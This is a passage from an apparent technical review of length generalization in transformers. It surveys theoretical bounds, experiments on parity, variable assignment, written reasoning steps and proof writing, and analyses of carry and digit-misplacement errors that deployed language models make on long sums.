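An exponential training length would require an enormous number of examples, because there are about 10³⁰ binary strings of just 100 symbols. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, show that a much smaller selection is enough. They describe strings by their repetitions, so that a thousand 1s, a 0 and another thousand 1s become 1¹⁰⁰⁰ 0 1¹⁰⁰⁰. For C-RASP₊ and for C-RASP programs of depth one, any two different programs give different outputs on some string whose description has a length polynomial in the size of the programs. This reduces the number of examples needed to guarantee success from doubly exponential to exponential.

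The result helps with an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory. Suppose the task is to accept strings with an even number of 1s and at most 2k of them. Unlike plain parity, this bounded version has a program, which simply lists the cases:

#[1] = 0 or #[1] = 2 or … or #[1] = 2k

The theory therefore predicts that transformers will eventually extend it to longer strings, but experiments show that they fail even with a limit of around 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point to the length of the program. It has k + 1 cases, so their bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. A majority task that also requires more than k 1s has a much shorter program:

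#[1] > k and #[1] > #[0]

Here only the number k gets longer, and its length in binary is about log k, so the bound is just polynomial in k. Zetzsche and colleagues also prove that bounded parity has no comparably short program in these languages. In their experiments, networks trained to check for more than k 1s, a task with a short program, were almost perfect on longer inputs, but networks failed on bounded parity at moderate k.

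These bounds give a number of examples that is sufficient, so they do not prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many. They still allow a more precise prediction than knowing only whether any program exists.

### When a few long strings beat many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) calculates how adding more training strings compares with adding longer ones. One task is to detect whether a string contains every symbol of an alphabet. With 15 different symbols, the answer for any string shorter than 15 is "no", so a network that always answers "no" fits any number of such examples. Only about one in 335,000 random strings of length 15 contains every symbol, compared with nearly half of those of length 45.

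The theory covers transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings. As such a network reads a string, it can pass through a chain of stages but never return to an earlier one. In the alphabet task, the stages correspond to the set of symbols seen so far. Henry and colleagues derive a number C such that if a trained network differs from the rule at all, it differs on some string of at most C symbols. They then prove that, with high probability, the error rate on strings at least as long as those in training is at most

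ρB / (N · a(K)).

Here N is the number of training strings and K their maximum length. B depends mainly on the size of the networks, and ρ = s/(s − 1) for an alphabet of s symbols. The function a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. A random string reaches the end of its chain with probability at least a(K).

The table gives values for a two-symbol alphabet and C = 10. Each value is a multiple of the number of strings that would be needed if every string reached the end of its chain.

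| Length of training strings | Strings needed | Symbols needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 40 |

For strings shorter than 10 symbols, the theorem guarantees nothing, however many strings there are. Just above that length, adding a few symbols to each string greatly reduces the number of strings needed. Beyond about 25 symbols, longer strings mostly add work.

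Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers trained normally and tested on strings five times as long as the training strings. More complex rules required longer strings and more of them, while the size of the trained network mattered little. They kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, as the theory requires. The theory does not yet give realistic numbers for a particular network, because its bounds contain very large constants that depend on the set of numbers the computer can represent.

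### The share of parameter settings that work

One of the idealised learners in that theory draws parameters at random until they fit the training data, so it is more likely to find solutions that occupy a larger share of all possible parameter settings. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculate this share directly, as the probability that a network with every parameter drawn uniformly between −B and B is correct on every string of length n. Their networks have one layer, one attention head and a fixed width. They also multiply attention scores by log n, which lets the head stay focused on one position as the string gets longer.

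The table shows how the share depends on n. It also gives the accuracy of trained networks, averaged over 20 seeds, on strings about ten times as long as the longest training strings. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Task | Share of exact settings | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First symbol | constant | 100% |
| Majority | about 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Lookup | about 1/n³ | 59.6% |
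| Parity | 0 | not trained |

To look up the first symbol, a model only needs attention scores that fall steadily from the first position onwards. If its parameters achieve this with some margin, small changes to them don't cause errors at any length.

For majority, the network has to separate strings with (n − 1)/2 ones from strings with (n + 1)/2. Their averages differ by about 1/n, so the threshold must fall in a gap that narrows as n grows. The extra factor of log n appears because the gap is even narrower when the scaled attention favours one of the two symbols.

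Lookup requires the attention score at position j to be highest when j = k, for every possible index k. The score −(j − k)² does this, but the network has to build it from separate terms in j and j², which works only if two combinations of its parameters cancel exactly. The effect of an error grows as k² for the first combination and as k for the second, so the same errors have 100 and 10 times the effect at index 500 as at index 50. For lookup to work up to length n, the first combination must be accurate to about 1/n² and the second to about 1/n, and the product of these tolerances is about 1/n³.

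For parity, the correct answer changes every time the number of 1s rises by one. The output stage has h simple units and can change its answer at most h + 1 times as that number rises. With eight units, no setting computes parity for strings of ten or more symbols. This result applies to the one-layer design, so it does not contradict Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer.

Based on this analysis, Zhu and Chiang modified the lookup network to eliminate the error proportional to k². The share of exact settings rose to about 1/n, and accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 60% to 85%. In the original design, trained networks with smaller errors in the two combinations also did better on longer strings. These results are good evidence that the calculation identifies a real cause of failure.

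But the share does not always predict accuracy. When Zhu and Chiang added a wave-shaped position encoding to the majority network, the share fell to about 1/(n³ log n), yet accuracy was 87.5%, slightly higher than without the encoding. Training does not draw parameters uniformly, so it can end up more often in regions with many good solutions. The proofs also do not cover deeper networks or layer normalisation.

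Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, reach a related result for heads that choose positions without regard to the symbols there. A head with a relative encoding can learn to attend to the previous position and do the same in longer strings. Copying the first half of a string into the second requires attending back by half the total length, and no fixed relative pattern with a single clear peak can do this at all lengths. The theory does not cover tasks such as addition and sorting, where the correct position depends partly on the symbols.

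### Building the structure of the rule into the network

All these theories concern networks of a fairly standard design. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, instead designed a small transformer around a particular kind of rule, the evaluation of fully bracketed expressions. The version for Boolean expressions has only 280 trainable parameters. It runs a single layer repeatedly and simplifies the innermost brackets each time:

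1. It counts opening and closing brackets from both ends to find the most deeply nested parts.
2. Within each of these parts, attention adds up the vectors of the values and the operator.
3. A small feed-forward network turns the sum into the value of that part.
4. The network leaves everything else unchanged and repeats the process until no brackets remain.

In the expression ((1 ∨ 0) ∧ (~0)), ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ~ means "not". The first round reduces it to (1 ∧ 1), and the second reduces that to 1. The number of rounds equals the nesting depth, so deeper expressions get more computation.

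Ito and colleagues proved that a network with suitable parameters evaluates every such expression correctly. They also trained networks from random starting values on expressions of depth 1 and 2. Nine of ten runs on Boolean expressions reached an exact solution. These networks made no errors on 100 test expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, some of them more than 7,000 tokens long. Networks for arithmetic modulo 10 and for nested operations on lists of digits were equally accurate.

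Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same data to check whether the brackets alone made the task easy. On the Boolean task, the models that learned the training depths scored only 50% to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. On the other two tasks, accuracy also collapsed beyond the training depths, but only one in five runs had learned those depths.

The arithmetic version could in principle compute parity. Adding the bits of a string modulo 10 gives the last digit of the number of 1s, and that digit is odd exactly when the parity is odd. If the brackets group the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, a string of 1,024 bits has a depth of only 10. But someone has to insert the brackets first, and the brackets supply part of the procedure, much as index hints do in addition. The design also cannot handle long addition directly, because it evaluates each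 bracketed part separately and has no way to pass carries from column to column.

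## Variable assignment: pretraining, scale and written working

The theories in the previous section mostly concern networks that learn a single task from random starting values. A pretrained language model has already learned from other data, and it may have thousands of times as many parameters. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues examined whether these advantages help a model follow a rule on longer inputs. They fine-tuned several sizes of LaMDA, a Google language model, on parity and on variable assignment, a task in which the model receives a Python program and has to give the final value of the variable in the last line.

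The table shows the values of both variables after each line of a small example. The operation "xor" gives True when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Line | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| a = True | True | not yet set |
| b = False | True | False |
| b = a or b | True | True |
| a = not b | False | True |
| b = a xor b | False | True |

The answer is True. Going through the lines in order and tracking the current value of every variable solves a program of any length. Parity needs the same kind of tracking, but of a single value.

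### Fine-tuning at four model sizes

The fine-tuned models had 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. For variable assignment, they trained on programs with 3 to 8 operations and were tested on programs with up to 19. Nearly every line in these programs affected the answer. For parity, they trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits and were tested on strings of 3 to 40 bits. There were about 1.5 million programs and 1 million bit strings.

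All four models were almost perfect on programs of the training lengths but got rapidly worse on longer ones. Size made little difference on either task, even though the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest. Pretraining did not seem to help much either. In preliminary experiments, Anil and colleagues trained the same networks from random starting values and often reached accuracy similar to that of the pretrained models, at both short and long lengths.

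The training settings mattered more. On parity, runs of pretrained models with different step sizes and batch sizes ended with about the same loss at the training lengths but very different accuracy at other lengths, which is another example of underspecification.

### Programs with shuffled lines

To find out how much of the remaining accuracy came from clues, Anil and colleagues trained more models on the same kind of program with the operations in random order. In the example above, swapping the third and fourth lines changes the final value of b from True to False. A model that sees the lines in random order therefore cannot find the answer by running the program.

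Shuffling leaves some clues in place. If both inputs are equally likely to be true or false, "or" gives True three times in four and "and" only once in four. A program with many "or" lines is therefore more likely to end in True, and a model can count those lines whatever order they are in. This clue probably weakens with length, because the last few operations matter most and the overall count is a weaker guide to them in a long program than in a short one.

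On programs longer than those in training, the models trained on shuffled lines did about as well as those trained on real programs. The comparison covered the three smaller model sizes. Accuracy fell in both groups beyond the training lengths, and Anil and colleagues describe the drop as even more dramatic for the shuffled programs.

This is strong evidence that the models relied on clues, because the two groups differed only in whether their training programs had the lines in the right order. If the models trained on real programs could run longer programs even part of the time, they should have beaten models that could not run any. They had no measurable advantage, so clues that don't depend on line order are enough to explain their accuracy.

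But equal accuracy does not prove that the two groups used the same method. A model that runs the program but gets each step wrong 10% of the time would give the right final value for a chain of 15 negations only 52% of the time. Any two methods that work badly on long programs will score close to chance, so their accuracies will look alike. A closer comparison would check whether both groups give the same wrong answers, or whether a model trained on real programs changes its answer when someone reorders the lines of a long program.

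A second experiment makes another possible cause, untrained positions, less likely. It used more varied programs, in which many lines had no effect on the answer. Anil and colleagues sorted these programs by the longest chain of assignments leading to the final variable. In the example, this chain has three links: the last b depends on a, which depends on the previous b, which depends on the starting values. After training on programs of up to 16 lines, a model did about as well on programs with 20 operations as on shorter ones with equally long chains, so extra lines alone did little harm.

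The models also learned programs with short chains first. This suggests that they resolved many assignments in parallel instead of going through the program line by line. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow only a limited number of links this way.

A version of parity separates length from difficulty more completely. Every string had 30 bits, and only the number of 1s varied, from 10 to 20 in training and from 1 to 30 in the test. Accuracy was 100% within the training range and no better than guessing outside it. When a string had far more 1s than 0s, or far fewer, the models always gave the same answer, so their accuracy on these strings alternated between almost 100% and 0% each time the number of 1s rose by one. Since all strings were equally long, the models must have learned a shortcut tied to the counts that occurred in training.

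### Teaching the models to write steps

Anil and colleagues then fine-tuned models to write their working before the answer. For parity, the working is the parity after each bit, so for the string 11011 it is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. For variable assignment, the model copies the program and adds the variable's new value in a comment after each line. The models still failed on longer inputs.

Accumulated errors cannot explain this, because on long strings the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which they wrote correctly for short strings. The models might also have failed because they stopped too early or had to handle unfamiliar distances between tokens. To rule out these causes, Anil and colleagues added filler symbols that kept constant both the total number of tokens and the distance between each bit and its step. The models became more accurate but were still far from reliable.

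To write the fourth step for 11011, a model needs only the fourth bit and the parity of the first three. When Anil and colleagues used filler to replace all the bits and earlier steps that a given step didn't need, accuracy was perfect at every length tested. The irrelevant input bits reduced accuracy more than the earlier steps did.

So the models could update the parity but had trouble finding the right bit among many others. Hiding the other bits removes that difficulty, much as column markers do in long addition.

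### Worked examples in the prompt

A pretrained model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Anil and colleagues tried this with a LaMDA model of 128 billion parameters. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin that each named person either flips or leaves alone, and put a few short solved problems in the prompt.

The model could then write complete solutions for 20 flips after seeing examples with about three, and its answers were much more accurate than guessing. Earlier work had tested only up to four flips. Prompting with worked steps was also the only approach without fine-tuning that improved with model size. Each flip in the story had a number, which may have helped the model find its place. Counting up instead of down made no significant difference.

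In most of the remaining errors, the model instead extended the format of the solution correctly but filled in the wrong state. Fine-tuning it with solved examples in every prompt improved accuracy further, and the error rate per step then stayed roughly constant. For the models fine-tuned without examples, the error rate jumped as soon as the input exceeded the training length.

Variable assignment benefited much less. The model handled longer programs poorly before fine-tuning, and examples in the prompt made little difference to the fine-tuned results. The model also did badly on parity written in abstract symbols instead of coin flips, with or without fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues suggest that worked examples help when pretraining has already given the model some ability at the task in that form. They did not test this idea rigorously, but it would explain why pretraining helped with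 the coin story and not with ordinary fine-tuning, where the model has to learn the skill from scratch.

### Training on a fixed number of steps

These results come from models that are several generations old. Zhao and colleagues, whose models could transform strings of four letters but not of three or five, later examined the steps that newer models write out. In their tests, F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to HUSP, a model writes UHFC as the intermediate step and HFCU as the answer.

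After fine-tuning on problems with exactly two operations, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion both solved 100% of new problems with two operations and 0% of problems with one. On problems with three operations, Llama scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%. Networks trained from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, failed in similar ways outside their training data.

Scoring the steps and the answers separately shows what the models had learned. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, which should give HUSP again. It wrote the correct first step, UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU.

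When the task was F2 followed by F1, models trained on the opposite order got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. They would have scored perfectly on a test of answers alone, because these two operations give the same result in either order and the memorised sequence happened to produce the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is largely pattern matching limited by the training data. Their results on step counts support a narrower claim, that a model trained on examples with a single number of steps learns to write exactly that many steps. Models trained on text of varying length did better at new string lengths, and models quickly learned new combinations of operations when these made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

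The theory that accompanies these experiments does not settle the matter. It states that, with high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + sampling error,

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test contains only lengths that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest loss that can occur. The bound therefore allows complete failure but does not predict it.

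### Steps that are easier to look up

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* examines which formats for writing out steps still work on longer problems. It identifies two operations that become unreliable as the text grows: returning to a particular place in a long string, and finding the latest of several entries for the same item. Variable assignment requires the second. To evaluate "b = a xor b" near the end of a long program, a model must find the most recent values of a and b among many outdated ones.

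The paper proves a limit under an idealised form of training similar to that of Huang and colleagues. With a fixed set of symbols and a standard position encoding, written steps reliably extend to longer inputs only for problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve using majority-vote gates. Transformers that write no steps are confined to the same class. With written steps, suitable parameters can in principle carry out any computation, but the proof shows that training on shorter examples does not guarantee that the model learns them. Parity belongs to TC⁰, so this limit does not rule out solving it reliably on longer inputs.

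Two changes to the format remove the limit. One is to give every position a unique label, called a signpost, from a supply that grows with the input. The other is to record changes of value instead of values. In the example program, b starts as False, and the log contains one change of b from False to True and none in the other direction. The current value of a true-or-false variable that starts as False is

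(changes from False to True) − (changes from True to False),

with 1 for True and 0 for False. Here the result is 1, so b is True. The order of the entries does not matter, and a network can count all of them instead of searching for the last. With both changes, transformers can learn to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, on longer inputs. This result also assumes idealised training.

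For parity, the working in the new format alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more entry than the string has 1s. The string 1101 has three 1s, so the working is even, odd, even, odd, and the last entry is the answer. Each step compares the number of entries so far with the number of 1s, without having to find any particular bit.

Small transformers with 25 million parameters were trained on problems of length up to 30. With the new parity format they remained accurate up to length 60, while an ordinary step-by-step format failed. On a task that tracks the order of five objects through rearrangements, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved accuracy further. These figures come from the three best seeds for each format, selected partly on longer problems, so they show that the formats can work but don't measure how often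 training succeeds.

The formats also helped three pretrained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models read programs that repeatedly assign constants to variables and had to give the final values without writing any steps. Comments with the old and new values, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0", raised accuracy in all three models, although the comments only repeated information from the program. The programs required no calculation, so the difficulty must have been in finding the latest value. Outside such artificial tasks, it is often unclear what a log of changes should contain.

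### When writing a proof lowers accuracy

*Boule or Baguette?* uses more than 23 million statements of propositional logic to compare models that write proofs with models that answer directly. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For a false statement, the written working records a search that tries every option and fails. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on statements with proofs up to the median length, and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

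| Type of statement | Number | Usually better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of "and", "or" and "if … then" | 3.6 million | writing a proof |
| Only "if … then" | 11 million | writing a proof |
| Whether an item occurs in a list joined by "or" | 8.7 million | answering directly |
| Whether two pigeons must share a hole | 51,000 | answering directly |

The first two types contain many different statements of a given size, and their proofs are mostly short. The other two have less variety, and the pigeon problems need the longest proofs. On these problems, models with 7 billion parameters that answered directly were ahead by up to 50 percentage points.

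Part of this gap arose because the researchers stopped any proof that reached the model's limit of about 32,000 tokens and counted the missing verdict as an error. In general, the models that wrote proofs wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected less often, so writing steps improved the judgements they completed. But a correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof.

The success of the direct answers also calls for caution, for two reasons. First, checking whether an item occurs in a list takes a single lookup, which attention can do without intermediate steps. Second, the 51,000 pigeon problems come from only 36 underlying statements, with the brackets placed in every possible way. The brackets do not affect whether a statement is true, so if the same underlying statements occurred in both training and testing, a model could have recognised them and recalled the answers. Testing on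 new underlying statements would show whether the direct models had learned the rule.

The paper also analyses the simpler task mentioned earlier, judging whether a relation holds between two items. Here a one-layer network must determine whether two symbols belong to the same chain. The direct version receives only the two symbols. The other version first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain, so it only has to detect whether the first symbol is in the list. Because the list is the same however far apart the two symbols are, the network can generalise to greater distances. This version's accuracy did not depend on the number of chains, whereas the direct version's accuracy at new distances fell roughly with the square of that number.

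The network averages over all the symbols in a list, so one repeated symbol has less effect on the average as the list grows. Doubling the length of the network's vectors let the direct version learn chains twice as long, but the version with lists could learn chains only about 1.4 times as long. The paper does not claim that this dilution also explains the failures of the large models, where unfinished proofs were more prominent.

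All the models in these comparisons learned from fixed proofs that the researchers supplied. Many current models instead develop their own written reasoning through reinforcement learning, and they may learn to choose shorter steps or abandon unproductive searches.

### Short steps in a growing text

Written steps split a long computation into short ones, so a model running a 100-line program doesn't have to follow a chain of up to 100 links all at once. Each step applies one operation to one or two values, and the operation is no harder in line 100 than in line 3. But the model also has to find the current line and the latest values in a text that grows with every step.

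Suppose a model's error rate is 0.01% at the first step. If the rate stays constant, the model completes 99% of 100-step problems and 98% of 200-step problems without an error. If it grows in proportion to the number of steps already written, the model completes about 60% and 13%. In either case, the model would make an error within the first ten steps in fewer than 1% of problems, so a test on short problems would hardly distinguish the two cases.

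## Long sums given to deployed language models

To add two numbers, a language model has to find the right digits in a text that grows with the length of the sum. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured how often deployed models add correctly. Their prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They drew 100 pairs of random numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. They tested Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and three models from Google, where the researchers work: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B.

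Formatting cannot explain the low scores. Bie and colleagues removed commas, then checked whether the string of digits in the response most similar to the correct sum matched it exactly. If the sum was 1234, the response "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct.

The accuracy of all six models fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Some models did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones. A seventh configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution enabled, did much better.

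### Shifted numbers and missed carries

Bie and colleagues found that most wrong answers were of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted left or right. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match those of the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places in either direction, so an answer starting with 567900 would count here. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible six-digit openings, a random wrong answer would meet this test about 0.002% of the time.

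The other type involves a close carry, a column that sums to exactly 9 or 10, including any carry from the right. In 254 + 315 = 569, the units sum to 9, and a model that answers 579 has wrongly carried a 1. In 254 + 316 = 570, the units sum to 10, and a model that answers 560 has left out the carry. Bie and colleagues looked only at the first wrong digit from the left. They counted a close-carry error if this digit was too large by one and the column to its right summed to 9, or if it was too small by one and that column summed to 10. A digit that was off by one for an unrelated reason would meet this condition only about one time in ten.

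| Model | Digits per token | Errors of either type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Close carries caused most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while misalignment was more common in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. More than a third of GPT-5's errors were of neither type. Some models also failed to stop, writing answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, sometimes with thousands of digits.

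On sums of 40 to 80 digits, an answer with a close-carry error usually had only a few wrong digits, while a misaligned answer had many.

### Digits in groups of three

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers' length in digits was divisible by three, especially for longer numbers. The likely reason is its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It groups digits in threes from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter last group. The nine-digit number 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but the ten-digit number 1234567890 becomes 123, 456, 789 and 0.

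Bie and colleagues do not explain why a short last group causes misalignment. The reason may be that the groups match the thousands and millions only when the number's length is a multiple of three. In the ten-digit number 1,234,567,890, each of the three full groups cuts across a comma. A token's place value then depends on how many digits are left over at the end, and the model has to compute this before it can match tokens with the right columns.

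To see whether other models had the same repeating pattern, Bie and colleagues calculated how strongly each model's rate of misalignment errors repeated at every possible interval of length. An interval of three stood out for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's public tokenizers group digits in threes, and Anthropic's reported token counts for strings of digits suggest that Claude Opus 4.1 does too. The Google models, which appear to process each digit as a separate token, showed no such interval.

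The size of the shift also suggests that tokens are involved in these errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often moved a number by three places, and the Google models by one. Each shift is the width of one full token for that model, as if it had combined a token with the one next to its correct match. Some small networks trained only on addition made the same kind of mistake with single digits.

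This evidence is correlational, because Bie and colleagues did not change how a model splits its numbers. Singh and Strouse had done so in 2024 by adding separators that made GPT-4 read digits in groups of three, counted from the right, and its accuracy improved. But models that read every digit separately made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because a 100-digit number then takes up 100 tokens instead of 34, which leaves more positions to confuse.

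### How independent are the carry errors?

Bie and colleagues propose a simple formula for close-carry errors. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 20-digit sum contains about 4 and a 100-digit sum about 20. With p = 1%, the model would get 96% of the 20-digit sums and 82% of the 100-digit sums right. With p = 5%, it would get 81% and 36% right.

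To test the formula, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They chose p for each model so that the formula matched the observed error rate on these sums, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first failure. If errors are independent, the probability that a model gets exactly i close carries right before failing is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed counts were often near this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry, near the units.

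This test checks where errors occur within a sum, but not whether the same p applies to sums with 5 close carries and sums with 40. The formula can predict how accuracy falls with length only if it does.

A model that makes independent slips in a roughly correct procedure has a different fault from one that relies on a misleading clue. BERT relied on clues from its training data and failed on many deep logic problems from a second generator, where those clues misled it. A model that slips at random has no such group of inputs on which it is nearly always wrong. Its errors become rarer if p falls or the sum gets shorter. Repeating the calculation can expose these errors, but not those caused by a shortcut.

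But errors can look independent without being random. The digits in different columns of these sums were drawn independently, so a fixed fault that depends on a few neighbouring digits also causes errors in scattered columns. The hypothetical network that looked only two columns to the right would produce a similar pattern, but it would repeat its mistakes whenever it received the same sum. Distinguishing a fixed fault from random errors would require giving a model the same sum many times, or sorting its errors by the surrounding digits.

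Bie and colleagues sorted errors only by the column's total, including any carry from the right. A total of 9 can come from digits that sum to 9, or to 8 with a carry, and a total of 10 can come from digits that sum to 10, or to 9 with a carry. The columns further right affect whether a column produces a carry only when its own digits sum to 9, which is the case for just over half of close carries (totals of 9 or 10). A model that uses too few of the columns to the right, as Baeumel and colleagues concluded Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B do, would fail only on this half. A model that estimates column totals imprecisely would also fail on the rest. Separating the published errors by whether the column's digits sum to 9 would show which fault is more common.

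*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) contains a real example of a systematic fault that random sums do not reveal. An AI agent edited the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models so that they could add. Without the edits, the models lost accuracy as the numbers grew to 30 digits. The edited models from all ten official sessions made no errors on 3,000 test sums of 1 to 30 digits, although the agent had only been able to try sums of up to 12 digits. But the agent reported that the edited models can fail when the two digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns sum to 9. The expected number of five-column runs in 3,000 such random sums is only about 0.35, so the perfect score is compatible with a rule that stops working after a few columns.

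Other evidence suggests that models do make some carry errors by relying on how the digits look. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on several carry patterns at three stages of training. Accuracy was 96.8% to 100% when a carry had to travel across every digit, but only 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits looked as if they would produce a long carry but did not. A model that relied on the look of the digits would produce this difference. However, part of the gap may come from how varied the problems are. Sums in which a carry crosses every digit resemble one another, and the paper notes that some of these constructed problems are easier than more varied ones with shorter carries.

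### Noise that builds up over a long text

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the idea that a model's errors at different output tokens are independent, finding that the formula this implies fits their data poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, usually with 200 problems at each length. All three models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

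Their explanation starts from attention. Each step of an addition needs only a few tokens, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and these small disturbances add up over a long text. The model uses the same parameters at every step, so a disturbance that affects one step tends to affect the next as well. Raju and Netrapalli represent the largest disturbance during a calculation as a vector with q components. Each component follows a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the length c of the problem. The model writes a wrong token when the length of this vector exceeds a threshold. The probability of a correct answer is then

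a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows this simpler case with r = 0.004, close to the values fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition. The last column assumes independent errors in each digit, at a rate chosen to give the same accuracy at 20 digits.

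| Digits in each number | Noise that builds up | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 92% | 68% |
| 20 | 46% | 46% |
| 40 | 14% | 22% |
| 160 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Noise that builds up over a sum has little effect on short sums because it rarely reaches the threshold for causing an error. As sums get longer, accuracy falls steeply over a narrow range of lengths. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might conclude that the model could no longer carry out the procedure at that point, even though the noise per token had stayed the same.

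On ordinary addition, the formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses different procedures for different lengths, so that no single noise level describes it. They therefore wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and prescribes the procedure:

1. Split both numbers into lists of digits and reverse the lists.
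2. Pair the digits and add each pair.
3. Go through the list from left to right, keep the last digit of each sum and pass on the carry.
4. Reverse the list again and join the digits.

With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models. Prescribing the procedure also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 add longer numbers. The fitted values imply that accuracy falls to about 60% at 24 digits instead of 16 for Gemini, and at 32 digits instead of 16 for DeepSeek.

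The better fit supports the suspicion about changing procedures but does not prove it, because the new prompt also made the model write out every intermediate list, which could have made its errors more regular for other reasons. A good fit is also limited evidence for the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, but the fitted value for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the prescribed procedure is 0.56, which makes no sense as a count. A version of the formula in which the spread grows with the square root of the length fits their data about equally well.

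The formula is compatible with the results of Bie and colleagues. Their independence test used sums with a fixed number of close carries, so the sums were similar in length. Errors within such sums can be nearly independent even if p is higher in longer sums. If p rises with length, accuracy will fall faster than (1 − p)ⁿ with a constant p. But the two studies are hard to compare directly because Bie and colleagues do not report how much reasoning they allowed the models.

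If irrelevant tokens cause the noise, labels that identify the relevant ones should reduce it. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that the digit in the hundreds place becomes the coefficient of x², and then multiply the polynomials. Flash was more accurate with this prompt than either Flash or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with the ordinary multiplication prompt. The powers of x mark each digit's place, much as index hints do in small networks trained on addition.

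Multiplication also makes it easier to separate errors in reading a problem from errors in calculating the answer. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same problems as text, images and sound. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits, which gives 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Above this value, accuracy was often close to zero. The models still identified the content correctly more than 99% of the time on matched perception tests, so most of the errors were in the calculation.

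### Inside models that add short numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how language models, mainly Llama, compute a short sum in a single pass, without writing any steps. They found no single procedure for addition. Instead, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range or a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. Each heuristic is unreliable alone, but together they often produce the right answer.

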